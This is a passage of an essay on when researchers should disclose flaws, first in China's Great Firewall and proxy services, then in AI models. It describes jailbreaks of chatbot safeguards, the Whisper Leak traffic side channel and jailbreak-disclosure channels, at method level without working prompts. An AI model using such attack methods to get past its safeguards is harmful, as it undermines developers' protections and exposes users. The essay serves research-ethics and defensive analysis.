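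An earlier change makes the email a less certain explanation. On September 30, 2024, almost four months before the email, traffic from abroad had already stopped triggering the filter at most of the team's machines in China, with exceptions in Beijing and Guangzhou. The March change may have completed something the engineers had started for their own reasons, such as saving computing power. There was one such change in the 290 days between the start of QUIC blocking and the email, which suggests about a 16% chance of another in the 50 days after it. Even if the email were certain to produce a change within those 50 days, the March change would multiply the odds that the email was responsible by only about six. This is moderate evidence that the report worked, and better evidence that reporting didn't backfire, since the filter ended up inspecting less traffic than before.

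The researchers then published an attack that still worked from inside China. They argued that the censor was unlikely to remove the filter, so public awareness was the best protection left. Publication lets people other than the censor act, because any network operator can block forged addresses. Skilled attackers probably learned little from it, since the papers by Bock and co-authors had described the method four years earlier. But an ordinary user in China can do almost nothing with the warning, so the benefit depends on operators who may never read the paper.

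### Two questions that decide most cases

Neither team stated a general rule, but their decisions follow from whether the flaw endangers users and whether fixing it would let the censor block more.

| Endangers users? | Repair would let the censor block more? | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Tell the censor promptly, then publish | Wallbleed, and the attack that cuts connections |
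| No | Yes | Don't tell the censor privately. Tell tool developers, then decide whether to publish | Overloading the QUIC filter |
| No | No | Publish as usual, with no duty to report | The fixed order in which the GFW gives out false addresses |
| Yes | Yes | Unresolved | A leak in a filter that also misses forbidden sites because of the same error |

In the third example, Fan and colleagues noticed that each process in the forging devices works through a list of false addresses in the same order, which helped them tell the processes apart. Randomising the list would make the firewall harder to study but wouldn't block anything new, and the fixed order doesn't harm users.

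"Users" has to include everyone whose connection the flaw can affect, not only people trying to evade censorship. Most people whose traffic leaked through Wallbleed had probably never used a circumvention tool, and a flood of amplified traffic can hit someone in a country with no censorship.

The second question is hard because the censor chooses the repair. Zohaib and colleagues considered how the GFW could stop the attack that cuts connections and still censor QUIC. It could wait for the server's reply before blocking, since a reply would show that the connection was probably real. But the filter would then have to track whole connections, which might also defeat tools that get through by sending a meaningless packet first. In that case, a report meant to protect users would have cut off some of them. The researchers thought this repair would take a lot of resources and be unreliable, and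 the GFW's engineers chose a different one.

Repairs can also weaken censorship. The 2010 flaw that inspired Sakamoto and Wedwards involved pointers, which a lookup can use in place of part of a name. The censor repaired the flaw, and by 2014 the device had stopped interpreting pointers. An independent researcher then showed that lookups with unusual pointers could get past it. Before reporting a flaw, researchers should therefore list the repairs the censor could realistically make and consider how each would affect the tools people are using.

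They should also treat each flaw separately, as the QUIC team did when it left the overload out of its email. Even then, a report on one flaw may lead engineers to examine the whole filter and find others. Developers whose tools depend on one of those other flaws should hear about the report before it goes out, so that they can prepare an alternative.

### When a repair would both protect users and block more

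The two teams' reasons don't settle the last case in the table, where a single flaw hurts both users and the censor. Fan and colleagues discussed an error that lets connections through without adding to users' risk. Zohaib and colleagues could separate a flaw that hurt users from another that hurt only the censor, which isn't possible when one flaw does both.

Whether researchers should report a flaw doesn't depend on how likely the censor is to act on the report. Suppose that a report raises the chance of a repair by *p*, and that the repair would prevent *D* thefts of private data a month but make *B* people lose access to blocked sites. On average, reporting then prevents *pD* thefts a month and makes *pB* people lose access. Both sides are multiplied by *p*, so a small *p* makes the decision less important without changing which choice is better. If *D* is 1,000 and *B* is 50,000, researchers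 should report the flaw if they think that one theft is worse than 50 people each losing access for a month.

The estimates of *D* and *B* would be poor. A team can test whether a flaw leaks data but can rarely tell whether criminals are using it, and it may not know how many people rely on the gap. The comparison also sets some people's interests against others'. Someone who never visits a blocked site gets only the risk of theft from the flaw, while someone who depends on a forbidden news source may accept that risk. Researchers abroad have no obvious right to choose between them.

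Researchers can sometimes avoid the choice by reducing the danger without the flaw being repaired. A leak like Wallbleed exposes only unencrypted traffic, so they could ask the services whose data appears most often to encrypt it, without explaining how they had seen it. They could also ask network operators to block packets with forged sender addresses. If such measures prevent most of the harm, *D* becomes small and the gap can stay open for the people who use it. If they don't, researchers have to decide how much data theft to accept in order to preserve that access, and neither study offers a way to do that.

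## Deciding what to leave out of the paper

Researchers who decide to publish can still withhold parts of the work. A censor may learn little from a finding and a lot from the code behind it, or the reverse, so researchers need to decide about each part separately.

| Part | What withholding it protects | What it costs other researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The finding | Users of a tool that nobody has repaired yet | They may spend months rediscovering it |
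| The method | Servers that the method would expose | They can't judge whether the finding is right |
| The code | The time a censor would need to write its own | They have to rewrite it, and can't look for bugs in the original |
| The data | People and servers recorded in it | They can't check the analysis or ask new questions |
| Names of services | Operators whom the police could arrest | They can't test the same services again |
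| The authors' names | Authors, relatives and colleagues within the censor's reach | They can't check the authors' interests or past work |

These costs are worth paying only if the censor can't easily rebuild the missing part from what the authors did publish.

### What the airport study held back

Habib and colleagues explain their choices in an ethics appendix. They withheld their list of airport portals and the fingerprints (the traces by which a program recognises a portal's software). They also replaced the names of the airports they tested with labels such as "Airport 6", to avoid increasing the risk to any one of them. Their supporting material contains cleaned-up analysis code, aggregate results and documentation, but no raw survey answers, Telegram histories, subscription credentials or code that could find airports in bulk.

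The authors did name seven Telegram channels that advertise airports, the largest of which had 82,467 members. The appendix explains that naming the channels helps others reproduce the work but also gives adversaries a lasting pointer to them. The authors decided to name them because anyone, including a censor, can find them by searching Telegram for the Chinese word for "airport". They didn't identify the people who run the channels.

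Leaving out the fingerprints hinders the censor more, but perhaps not much more. The paper names the two public templates behind most of the portals and gives one file path as an example of a fingerprint. It also explains that the team requested such files from the domains listed by 1,008 registries. A competent engineer could probably repeat the search from this description, so the omission is more likely to stop someone with less skill or patience, such as a local police officer who would use a ready-made list but wouldn't build one.

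Other researchers can still use the totals to estimate how many portals the team missed. The Telegram search found 615 portals built on the two main templates and the scan found 2,870. Together they found 3,275 different portals, so 210 turned up in both. The scan therefore caught about 34% of the portals advertised on Telegram. If it caught the same share of all portals, there were about 2,870/0.34, or 8,400, and the team found fewer than half of them. This estimate assumes that advertised portals are as easy to scan for as the rest. Without the list, other researchers can't check that assumption or investigate how many portals belong to the same operator, a question the team couldn't easily answer either.

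Hiding the names of services also keeps useful information from customers. The team tested whether 15 airports censored sites themselves. Twelve blocked sites about Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and nine blocked overseas news outlets. Customers can't learn from the paper which airports these were. The team did name the foreign tools it tested, and reported that Psiphon, NordVPN and three others didn't work in China. Treating the two groups differently makes sense, because Chinese police can arrest an airport operator in China much more easily than the staff of a foreign company.

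Removing a name doesn't always hide an identity. The paper reproduces one airport's log of blocked requests, including proxy node names and times to the second. Unless the authors altered these details, the operator or another customer might recognise them. The paper also quotes a survey respondent who describes complaining to an operator about a political symbol, and the operator may remember the complaint. Before publishing, researchers could ask someone who knows the business to try to identify the people and services in the draft.

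### Code and data that others can rerun

Zohaib and colleagues released much more of their work on China's QUIC filter. They put their code and data on GitHub, with an archived copy elsewhere, and supplied commands that redraw each figure. Their conference, USENIX Security, encourages this by having reviewers test the code and data behind accepted papers, called artefacts, and awarding badges to those that pass.

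Few reviewers have a computer in China, so the team gave them logins to two rented servers, one in Guangzhou and one in Oregon. In the first of four tests, the Guangzhou server sends the Oregon server a QUIC opening packet naming google.com, waits five seconds and sends some short follow-up packets. If only the opening packet arrives, the firewall has blocked the connection. A reviewer can run the test in about ten minutes.

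The four tests cover the filter's rules and one workaround, but not the two attacks in the paper. For the attacks, the instructions only explain how to regenerate the published results from stored measurements, so readers can check the analysis without overloading the filter or cutting anyone's connection. The team also protected some of the data. The tables on university network traffic use counts of connections and packets, and the file names suggest that the team anonymised some packet recordings.

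Fan and colleagues took a middle course with Wallbleed, releasing their code and anonymised data but deleting the raw captures when they published. They had considered analysing the leaks as they arrived and storing nothing, which would have been safer for the people whose traffic was in them, but they would have missed changes they weren't looking for. They acknowledge that four bytes per leak might have been enough for one of their discoveries, but they couldn't have known that beforehand.

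Deleting these data was a greater loss to other researchers than deleting the QUIC data would have been. Anyone with a server in China can repeat the QUIC tests while the filter behaves the same way, but the censor has repaired Wallbleed, so nobody can collect the leaks again. If the search for passwords contained an error, no one can rerun it on the original data. Deletion was still the right choice, because personal details can appear anywhere in the leaked memory and no program could reliably remove them all. Before deleting such data, a team could let an outside researcher rerun the main analysis on the team's machines.

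The different choices in the three studies fit what each dataset would expose. The QUIC data mostly describe the censor's filter and the team's own test traffic. The Wallbleed captures contained strangers' traffic, and the airport fingerprints lead to servers whose owners could go to prison. Eric Wustrow of the University of Colorado co-wrote all three studies, so differences in researchers' attitudes to openness probably don't explain the choices.

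A badge for open artefacts rewards release even when release is unwise. Habib and colleagues offered their artefacts for review only "to the extent legally and ethically possible", and the parts they held back from publication are missing from the artefacts too. Reviewers could therefore check the calculations but not whether a given portal was really an airport. Conferences could make that check possible by letting one trusted reviewer inspect sensitive material on the authors' computer, much as the QUIC team's reviewers logged in to its servers.

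### Working from leaked files

Researchers who use a leak decide what to extract from it and pass on. Sheffey and colleagues searched the leaked Geedge files for domain names, using a program that looked through documents, old versions of source code, packet recordings and text inside images. It found 14.4 million possible names, of which 6.9 million belonged to working domains. The team then tested these from China, Myanmar, Pakistan and Algeria.

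They found 298,955 blocked domains that were on neither of the two lists researchers most often use, one of popular sites and one of sensitive sites. These made up 93.7% of the blocked domains from the leak. This is partly because the leaked list is almost seven times as long as the list of popular sites. But in China the leaked domains were also more likely to be blocked, at 3.2% compared with 0.8% of the popular ones.

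In a short ethics statement, the team argues that the public interest outweighs any intellectual property concerns because Geedge's software has enabled human rights violations. They also say that the files were already public, and they promise to release their extraction code and the full list of domains.

The argument that the files were already public is weaker for the list than for the files themselves. Another government could have searched the leaked documents for domains worth blocking, but a finished list saves it the work. The leak also includes material on finding VPN servers. The statement also doesn't discuss the people whose browsing may have supplied some of the domains. The largest sources of blocked domains were datasets that Geedge's partner lab seems to have gathered from network taps. Their file names suggest that they list the most-visited domains. That would reduce the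 risk, since a domain that thousands of people looked up doesn't identify any of them. But the domain of a private server could identify its owner.

A narrower release would have avoided much of this. The roughly 319,000 blocked domains are less than 5% of the list. If the team published only those, a government would learn nothing new about its own blocking, although other governments could still copy that blocking. Researchers couldn't retest the other 6.6 million domains later, or test them in Kazakhstan and Ethiopia, where the team couldn't get a suitable connection. But the team could share those domains on request with researchers it trusts.

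### Authors' names and readers' languages

Wallbleed has eight authors, but only four list a university. The others give GFW Report, a "Shinonome Lab" or no affiliation, and the acknowledgments include several colleagues "who wish to remain unnamed". The paper cites a 2012 study by Sparks, Neo, Tank, Smith and Dozer, all names of characters in the *Matrix* films. Other pseudonyms look like ordinary names, which protects authors better because readers can't tell who is using one.

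A pseudonym that someone keeps for years is more useful to readers than "Anonymous". Fan and colleagues cite findings from 2010 and 2014 by a researcher called klzgrad, who also commented on their drafts, so readers can judge that person's work over time. They also cite two works by "Anonymous", from 2014 and 2020. The second entry has a dash instead of an author, which usually means that the same person wrote both, although these may be different people. But a lasting pseudonym is riskier for its owner, because investigators have more writing and code to compare with each new paper, and one mistake can link the owner to all the earlier work.

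Readers also can't tell whether an anonymous author sells a circumvention tool or has some other stake in the result. Co-authors who use their real names can partly make up for this by answering questions, dealing with a university's review board and confirming that they have asked their anonymous colleagues about conflicts of interest.

Authors who want to help users should also consider what language those users read. Fan's team published Wallbleed in English and Chinese. Translation seems to matter, because almost 97% of respondents to the airport survey chose to take it in Simplified Chinese rather than English. It probably helps users more than the censor, since the leaked files show that researchers who work on the firewall already study foreign papers.

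### What Russia forbids

Governments can also restrict what researchers publish. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) reported that in September 2023 Roskomnadzor, Russia's internet regulator, proposed blocking websites that encourage people to get around its blocks or explain how to do it. Roskomnadzor adopted the rules that November as Order No. 168. The order covers methods of circumvention, information on reaching prohibited sites, support for circumvention technology and offers to use or sell it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Roskomandzor order No. 168 amending criteria*. It took effect on March 1, 2024, and is due to expire in September 2029.

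The rules at first made some exception for scientific and technical information. On July 30, 2024, Roskomnadzor published a draft that would narrow it. www1.ru (2024) reported that scientific, technical and statistical information about VPNs used for circumvention would be prohibited from March 1, 2025, while information about other secure communication channels would stay exempt. *Information about VPN services banned in Russia* (Aliyeva, 2024) reported that the wording covered how such VPNs are built. The Moscow Times (2025) later wrote that in 2024 the authorities had banned writing about circumvention "even in scientific articles". That one-line summary doesn't establish exactly what the final exception covers, but researchers should assume that a paper explaining how a circumvention tool works is banned.

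Roskomnadzor had already acted against research data on September 11, 2024, when it told OONI that it was blocking a Russian-language page of charts about circumvention tools. Internet providers began blocking the same day and cut off all of OONI Explorer, the project's public database. The existing exception for statistical information evidently gave the charts little protection, even though the draft was not due to take effect for almost six months.

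The block probably spread to the whole database because encryption hides which page of a site someone is visiting. Researchers who want to keep Russian readers should therefore put material about circumvention on a different domain from their other data.

The penalty under Order No. 168 is blocking. Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025) reports that Roskomnadzor claimed to have blocked at least 8,700 websites with information on circumvention by April 10, 2025. An expert told the organisation that the ban had made it very hard to discuss ways round censorship effectively. Antipov explains in *Какие VPN заблокированы в России и какие из них незаконны* that using a VPN still carried no fine of its own in October 2026. But Russia has banned advertising VPNs since September 2025, with fines of up to 500,000 roubles for companies, according to www1.ru's *Roskomnadzor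 restricted access to 439 VPN services in Russia* (2026).

An author abroad therefore mainly risks losing Russian readers. A university in Russia could lose access to its whole website over one paper, and might also be fined if officials treated a favourable evaluation of a tool as advertising.

The order is aimed at circumvention, so an author trying to comply may be safer describing only how a filter works and leaving out how to get past it. But the description itself often reveals how to get past the filter. When Zohaib and colleagues report which port numbers make China's filter ignore a QUIC packet, they also tell readers how to avoid the filter.

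## Disclosure rules that carry over to alignment research

A paper that describes a filter can help people get past it, while a paper on alignment could help a government build a filter into an AI model. Ball and Hackemann (2026) make this argument in detail in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*. An alignment technique makes a model follow somebody's intentions, and it works equally well whether those intentions are good or bad. A method that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from explaining what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. If researchers make such refusals harder to get around, they do so for both topics.

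### What Chinese rules require of chatbots

Ball and Hackemann describe three points at which a developer can control a model. Filtering the training data has the deepest effect but costs the most, because the developer has to retrain the model from scratch. Further training on people's preferences or on written principles is cheaper, and its effects last unless someone trains them away. Hidden instructions and filters on the finished model's answers are easy to change but leave the model's knowledge intact. Ball and Hackemann regard written principles as especially flexible, since a developer can redirect the model by editing the text.

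They cite evidence from China for all three. For example, companies filter politically sensitive material out of training data, and Financial Times journalists saw the model Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal.

China's main technical rules for public chatbots are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025. It lists 31 risks, beginning with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. The list also includes harming the national image and undermining national unity, alongside terrorism, pornography and discrimination. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must avoid all 31 risks.

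An appendix describes how to test refusals. The company builds one bank of at least 500 questions the model should refuse and another of at least 500 it should answer. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions in the first bank and at most 5% of those in the second, which has to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". If a tester draws 300 questions from each bank, the model can make up to 15 mistakes on each set.

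Together these limits make censorship an alignment problem. A crude filter that blocked every question about the Communist Party would pass the refusal test but fail the other one. The model has to distinguish questions it may answer acceptably from questions it must decline, and research on reducing needless refusals helps with that. When monitoring finds a failure, the standard requires the company to correct the model by methods such as fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred answers). DeepSeek, Alibaba and CNCERT helped draft the standard. CNCERT is also the body to which two research teams chose to report flaws in the Great Firewall.

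The standard's English translators think it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts. But companies are already training models to prevent discussion of politically sensitive topics. In September 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University presented a modified DeepSeek model that Huawei called "nearly 100% successful" at this, Baptista reported for Reuters. Jackson (2025) reports in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* that the model's defences succeeded only a little over 40% of the time against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards.

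The worry is most serious for research on making models keep refusing when users try to trick them. The gap between those two figures shows that Huawei could already make a model refuse plain questions but couldn't yet make it resist such tricks, a problem that Western laboratories put a lot of safety research into.

Some people conclude that alignment is itself a form of censorship. An essay in Reboot argues this and calls for ways to circumvent it in language models. Others think the danger is exaggerated, because a government can simply ban models it dislikes, as China has done with Western ones. But this overlooks people who use the permitted Chinese models, which still have to give answers the government accepts. Ball and Hackemann take the argument seriously but don't want alignment research to stop, since poorly aligned models have already contributed to suicides and could help terrorists.

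Rules for disclosing flaws offer little guidance on publishing a general training method, because nobody can repair one. They apply much better when researchers find that a particular model misbehaves or that users can get past its safeguards.

### Tell those who can repair it first

Researchers who study circumvention tools try to warn developers before the public. AI researchers followed the same practice with Whisper Leak, a flaw that lets someone watching network traffic infer what a chatbot conversation is about. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as they produce it, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the pieces. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, trained programs to use these traces to recognise questions about whether money laundering is legal. For 17 of the 28 models tested, a program could pick out a fifth of those conversations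 without a false alarm.

The projection that this would still hold with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering is less certain than it sounds, because the tests used at most 11,716 unrelated conversations. Even if none of them caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3/11,716, or about 0.026%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a censor would get about 13 false alarms for every correct detection, so only about 7% of the flagged conversations would be about the target topic. The censor might still use the method to choose whom to watch.

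McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, say they notified 28 providers in June 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced the flaw on November 7, about five months later. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI all deployed defences, according to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*. OpenAI and Microsoft chose to add text of random length to each piece. For one model, this lowered the detection score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, though McDonald and Bar Or think this is probably enough to make current versions of the attack impractical.

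DeepSeek and Alibaba hosted some of the models tested. Telling the companies about this flaw is as easy to justify as telling CNCERT about Wallbleed, because fixing the flaw protects users from eavesdroppers and doesn't help the companies censor answers.

A jailbreak can be a harder case. 0DIN (2026), a Mozilla programme that pays for reports of AI flaws, lists a low-severity jailbreak that worked on 21 models from eight companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. According to the entry, it was disclosed on December 18, 2025, and published 214 days later, on July 20, 2026. If such a jailbreak also makes a Chinese model discuss forbidden subjects, it works as a circumvention tool, and reporting it helps the company block it. Ball and Hackemann mention the view that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", as VPNs are for people behind a firewall.

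Researchers should find out whether a jailbreak gets a model to answer political questions it would otherwise refuse before they decide which companies to tell. If the jailbreak also unlocks dangerous instructions, fixing it would protect people but also strengthen censorship. The firewall studies did not resolve this problem either.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of them, and Amazon called US officials on the night of June 11 to share its report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The government could restrict the model but not repair it, and the next day it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both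 models for everyone.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw (Tom's Hardware, 2026). On either account, no more than three days passed between the release and the order.

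According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on June 30, after the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. An agreed three-week embargo would have allowed enough time for this work and might have spared users the shutdown. However, officials who believed the flaw threatened national security had a reason not to leave the model online that long.

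### Ask what the paper adds to what the adversary knows

Censorship researchers often argue that the censor already knows what they are publishing, but they can rarely check this. AI researchers can check part of the claim by giving the same task to other public models. Anthropic did this with the Amazon report. In one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration.

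After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks used in cyberattacks. It scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily attackers can find it.

If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the grading stops there and the finding is classed as informational, the lowest grade. In one hypothetical example, a user tricks a model into finding Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw from 2021. That would have been serious in December 2021, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour would be graded informational today.

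Comparing a model's output with that of existing tools is sound, but the company that made the model shouldn't do it alone. Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that the Amazon finding was minor. It did ask an outside security expert, Katie Moussouris, to review the report, and Fortune (2026) describes the technique as a simple request to fix code. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that US government bodies reproduce a jailbreak and test it on models across the industry.

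A researcher also can't decide from a severity grade whether to publish. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that is already public gets the highest score for being easy to find, because the developer needs to fix it quickly. But repeating it in a paper would do little extra harm. Suppose a jailbreak would cause harm *H* each month if every attacker knew it, and a fraction *f* of them already do. Publication then adds at most *H*(1 − *f*) a month, which is close to zero for a well-known jailbreak even if *H* is large.

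### Separate the finding from the working code

Habib and colleagues described how they found illegal proxy businesses in China but withheld the fingerprints that would have made those businesses easy to find. Jailbreak researchers have more reason to describe their methods while withholding such details, because a censor that reads about a new way to detect proxies still has to build a detector, whereas a jailbreak may be a piece of text that anyone can copy into a chatbot.

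In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a safety researcher, emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful requests. He included screenshots of the model's answers, among them redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. More than nine months later, on August 3, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) made the episode public. It named the company and described the type of harm, but left out the prompts and the model's answers.

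The public therefore learned that the safeguards had failed and that the company had not replied, without learning how to repeat the attack. But readers have to trust the researchers' claim that the instructions were dangerous, which the company could dispute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that an independent organisation receive such reports and ask specialists to check the answers, which would largely solve this problem.

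McDonald and Bar Or were more open, explaining their method in detail and printing their test questions, which were about money laundering. But a program trained to recognise those questions wouldn't find dissidents. A government that wanted to find them would have to record its own examples of political conversations and train a program on those. Researchers can often make a publication safer by demonstrating a method on a topic that the likely adversary doesn't care about.

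### Protect people drawn into the experiment

Encore made strangers' browsers contact censored sites, and the Wallbleed team collected fragments of strangers' traffic for two years. McDonald and Bar Or avoided both problems by querying the chatbots from computers they rented and taking the unrelated questions from a public collection. They therefore had no private conversations to delete or withhold when they notified the providers in June 2025.

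Using an artificial test made the results less accurate, because real users ask follow-up questions, switch topics and have unreliable connections. The authors expect longer conversations to reveal more and noisy networks to reveal less. They could have settled this by recording real users, but the artificial test was enough to persuade several large companies to act.

Defending a model can involve far more people than attacking it. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30-day retention of customer data to study and stop jailbreaks. It therefore also stores the conversations of customers who will never attempt one. Unlike Encore's visitors, these customers can refuse by choosing another model, because Anthropic announced the policy. But stored conversations can leak or become subject to a court order, and the company should consider that risk when it decides how long to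 keep them.

### Do not treat an exemption as approval

Two university boards declined to review Encore, although it could have put visitors in danger. A board would probably have declined to review Whisper Leak too, because the researchers recorded only their own conversations and so had no human subjects under the American rules. But a government could use the method to identify people who discuss forbidden topics. The researchers addressed that danger by warning providers five months before publication, a step that no exemption would have required.

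Many researchers who find flaws in AI models work for companies and may never deal with a university board. They are more likely to encounter the ethics statements that conferences require. Ball and Hackemann point out that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, tells authors that "a simple statement" is enough if the effects of their work are well established. They also cite an analysis of statements from another conference in 2020, which found that most authors treated the subject superficially and focused on the benefits. Authors can meet the requirement with a stock sentence without considering who might misuse their paper.

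A government's silence is weak evidence of approval. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the June 9 release of Fable 5, and that officials had not objected. The government restricted the model three days after the release.

### Where AI companies are easier or harder to tell

Someone who finds a flaw in a commercial chatbot usually knows which company runs it, and the company can fix the flaw on its own servers for every user at once. Anthropic had its new classifier ready within 18 days of the government's order, while Outline took more than nine months to add the Shadowsocks workaround.

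AI researchers also have the beginnings of a shared reporting system. In July 2026 a group of universities released FLARE-AI, a reporting tool developed with 49 experts from 32 organisations, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). It can pass reports to CERT/CC, an American centre that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. Carnegie Mellon University, which hosts CERT/CC, says its experts will review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. A service like this would have helped the researchers who had to find every VPN company that had copied the same weak disguise, but FLARE-AI depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

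The companies' own channels vary widely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described them in August 2026:

| Channel | Who can report a jailbreak | What the researcher can say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | Can publish after agreeing the timing, and can tell other affected companies |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's reward programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Researchers whom the company accepts | Nothing without the company's consent, even after a repair |
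| Google's feedback buttons | Any user, but with no way to explain the method | No restriction, but no acknowledgement either |
| The safety email address of SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Anyone | No restriction, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply |

The permanent confidentiality agreements are worse than anything in the main circumvention cases. Frolov and colleagues could warn several tool developers about the same weakness and then publish, but a researcher who reports a weapons-related jailbreak to one AI company may be barred from telling another company whose model has the same flaw. Companies also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish.

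Researchers may break a company's terms of use just by testing its safeguards. In March 2025, Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, which presented a paper with 34 authors, called for better protection. Seventeen months later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still found that legal protections might not clearly cover jailbreaks. Both look for jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better terms, but they quote the companies' rules directly, so readers can check their complaint.

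Incentives explain part of the difference. A circumvention tool loses its users when a censor exploits a flaw, so its developers want to hear about problems early. An AI company also wants to prevent attacks, but a written report could help someone sue it later for ignoring a known danger. Researchers who intend to publish should therefore read the confidentiality terms before submitting anything, and use a channel that lets them set a publication date and warn other companies.

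## Where the comparison with alignment research fails

An invented paper can show where rules for disclosing flaws stop helping with a general training method.

Suppose a university team finds a way to train a language model to obey a written policy using 500 example conversations instead of 10,000, and the new method also reduces violations in difficult cases from 8% to 2%. The team tests it on a hospital's policy, which forbids the model to recommend a dose without asking about allergies. A bank could use the same method to stop its chatbot from revealing account details, and a Chinese company could use it to stop a chatbot from discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre.

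### The invented paper meets the earlier decisions

The experiment is safe to run, and there is nobody to ask for consent because the team uses its own model and made-up patients. But the danger comes from what other people do with the method later, and running the experiment carefully doesn't reduce that danger.

People who build censored chatbots will probably read the paper. Circumvention researchers write for tool developers and accept that censors will read their work too. This team is writing for AI developers, some of whom work for companies that Chinese rules require to censor. The team can't sort its readers into censors and everyone else, because a company like Alibaba might use the method to make one model refuse both poison recipes and political questions.

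Kerckhoffs's principle, that designers should publish the system and protect a small secret, helps the censor here. The only secret is the policy text, which each user of the method writes for itself. A censor could train a model with the public method and never reveal what it had told the model to avoid.

Telling anyone about the method before publication would not help. There is no flaw to patch, and the people the method might harm are future users of censored chatbots, who could do nothing with a warning. An embargo would only delay both the harm and the benefit to hospitals.

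For a censor, the flaw is that its chatbots sometimes disobey, and the paper offers a fix. That fix would protect users from wrong doses, but it would also let a censor block more. The firewall researchers did not resolve how to handle work that does both.

Leaving parts out of a publication doesn't help much either. A strong laboratory could rebuild the code from a description of the idea, while a hospital's software supplier might not be able to. Withholding the code could therefore hurt the users the team most wants to help.

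The team can't solve the problem by improving the method. If hospital chatbots face *H* difficult cases a month and censored chatbots face *C*, the method prevents 0.06*H* hospital errors and 0.06*C* forbidden answers. A better method would increase both numbers in the same proportion.

### An early warning about security norms

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that AI researchers were borrowing disclosure rules from computer security without checking whether those rules suited AI. The paper responded to a dispute over GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the gradual release that followed "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics of the delay also appealed to computer security practice. One of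 two master's students who rebuilt and published the model objected that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several.

A short delay before publication suits software flaws that a company can patch within weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe contrasted this with a case in which criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's trust in a familiar voice, which no update can fix. Similarly, in 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

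Shevlane and Dafoe proposed asking whether attackers and defenders would get the knowledge even if it weren't published, and whether they could apply it. For defenders, they also proposed asking whether a good defence exists and how hard it would be to spread. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They didn't weigh other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress, so their conclusion isn't a recommendation to withhold all such work.

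They also rejected the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, and told researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice for a conference or funder that sets rules, but it is less convincing for a single team, which may give up a publication and delay the censor by only a month.

Later writers have mostly accepted this conclusion while still treating it as uncertain. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) agrees that releasing AI openly favours attackers more than releasing ordinary software does, but calls the finding tentative because so many factors affect the balance between attack and defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists how to influence that balance as an open question, and warns that well-intentioned defensive research may add to the risks.

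The framework explains why the invented paper has no patch, but the team can't use it to decide whether to publish. In Shevlane and Dafoe's examples, attackers and defenders want opposite things. Here, the hospital and the censor both want an obedient model, and the team can't count attacks and defences to work out how many prevented dosing errors would justify more censorship.

### A weakness or a new ability

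A circumvention paper typically exposes a weakness that someone can fix, while an alignment paper gives its readers a new ability. But some circumvention papers also give readers a new ability. Frolov and colleagues published a working method for detecting proxies, although they also recommended a countermeasure.

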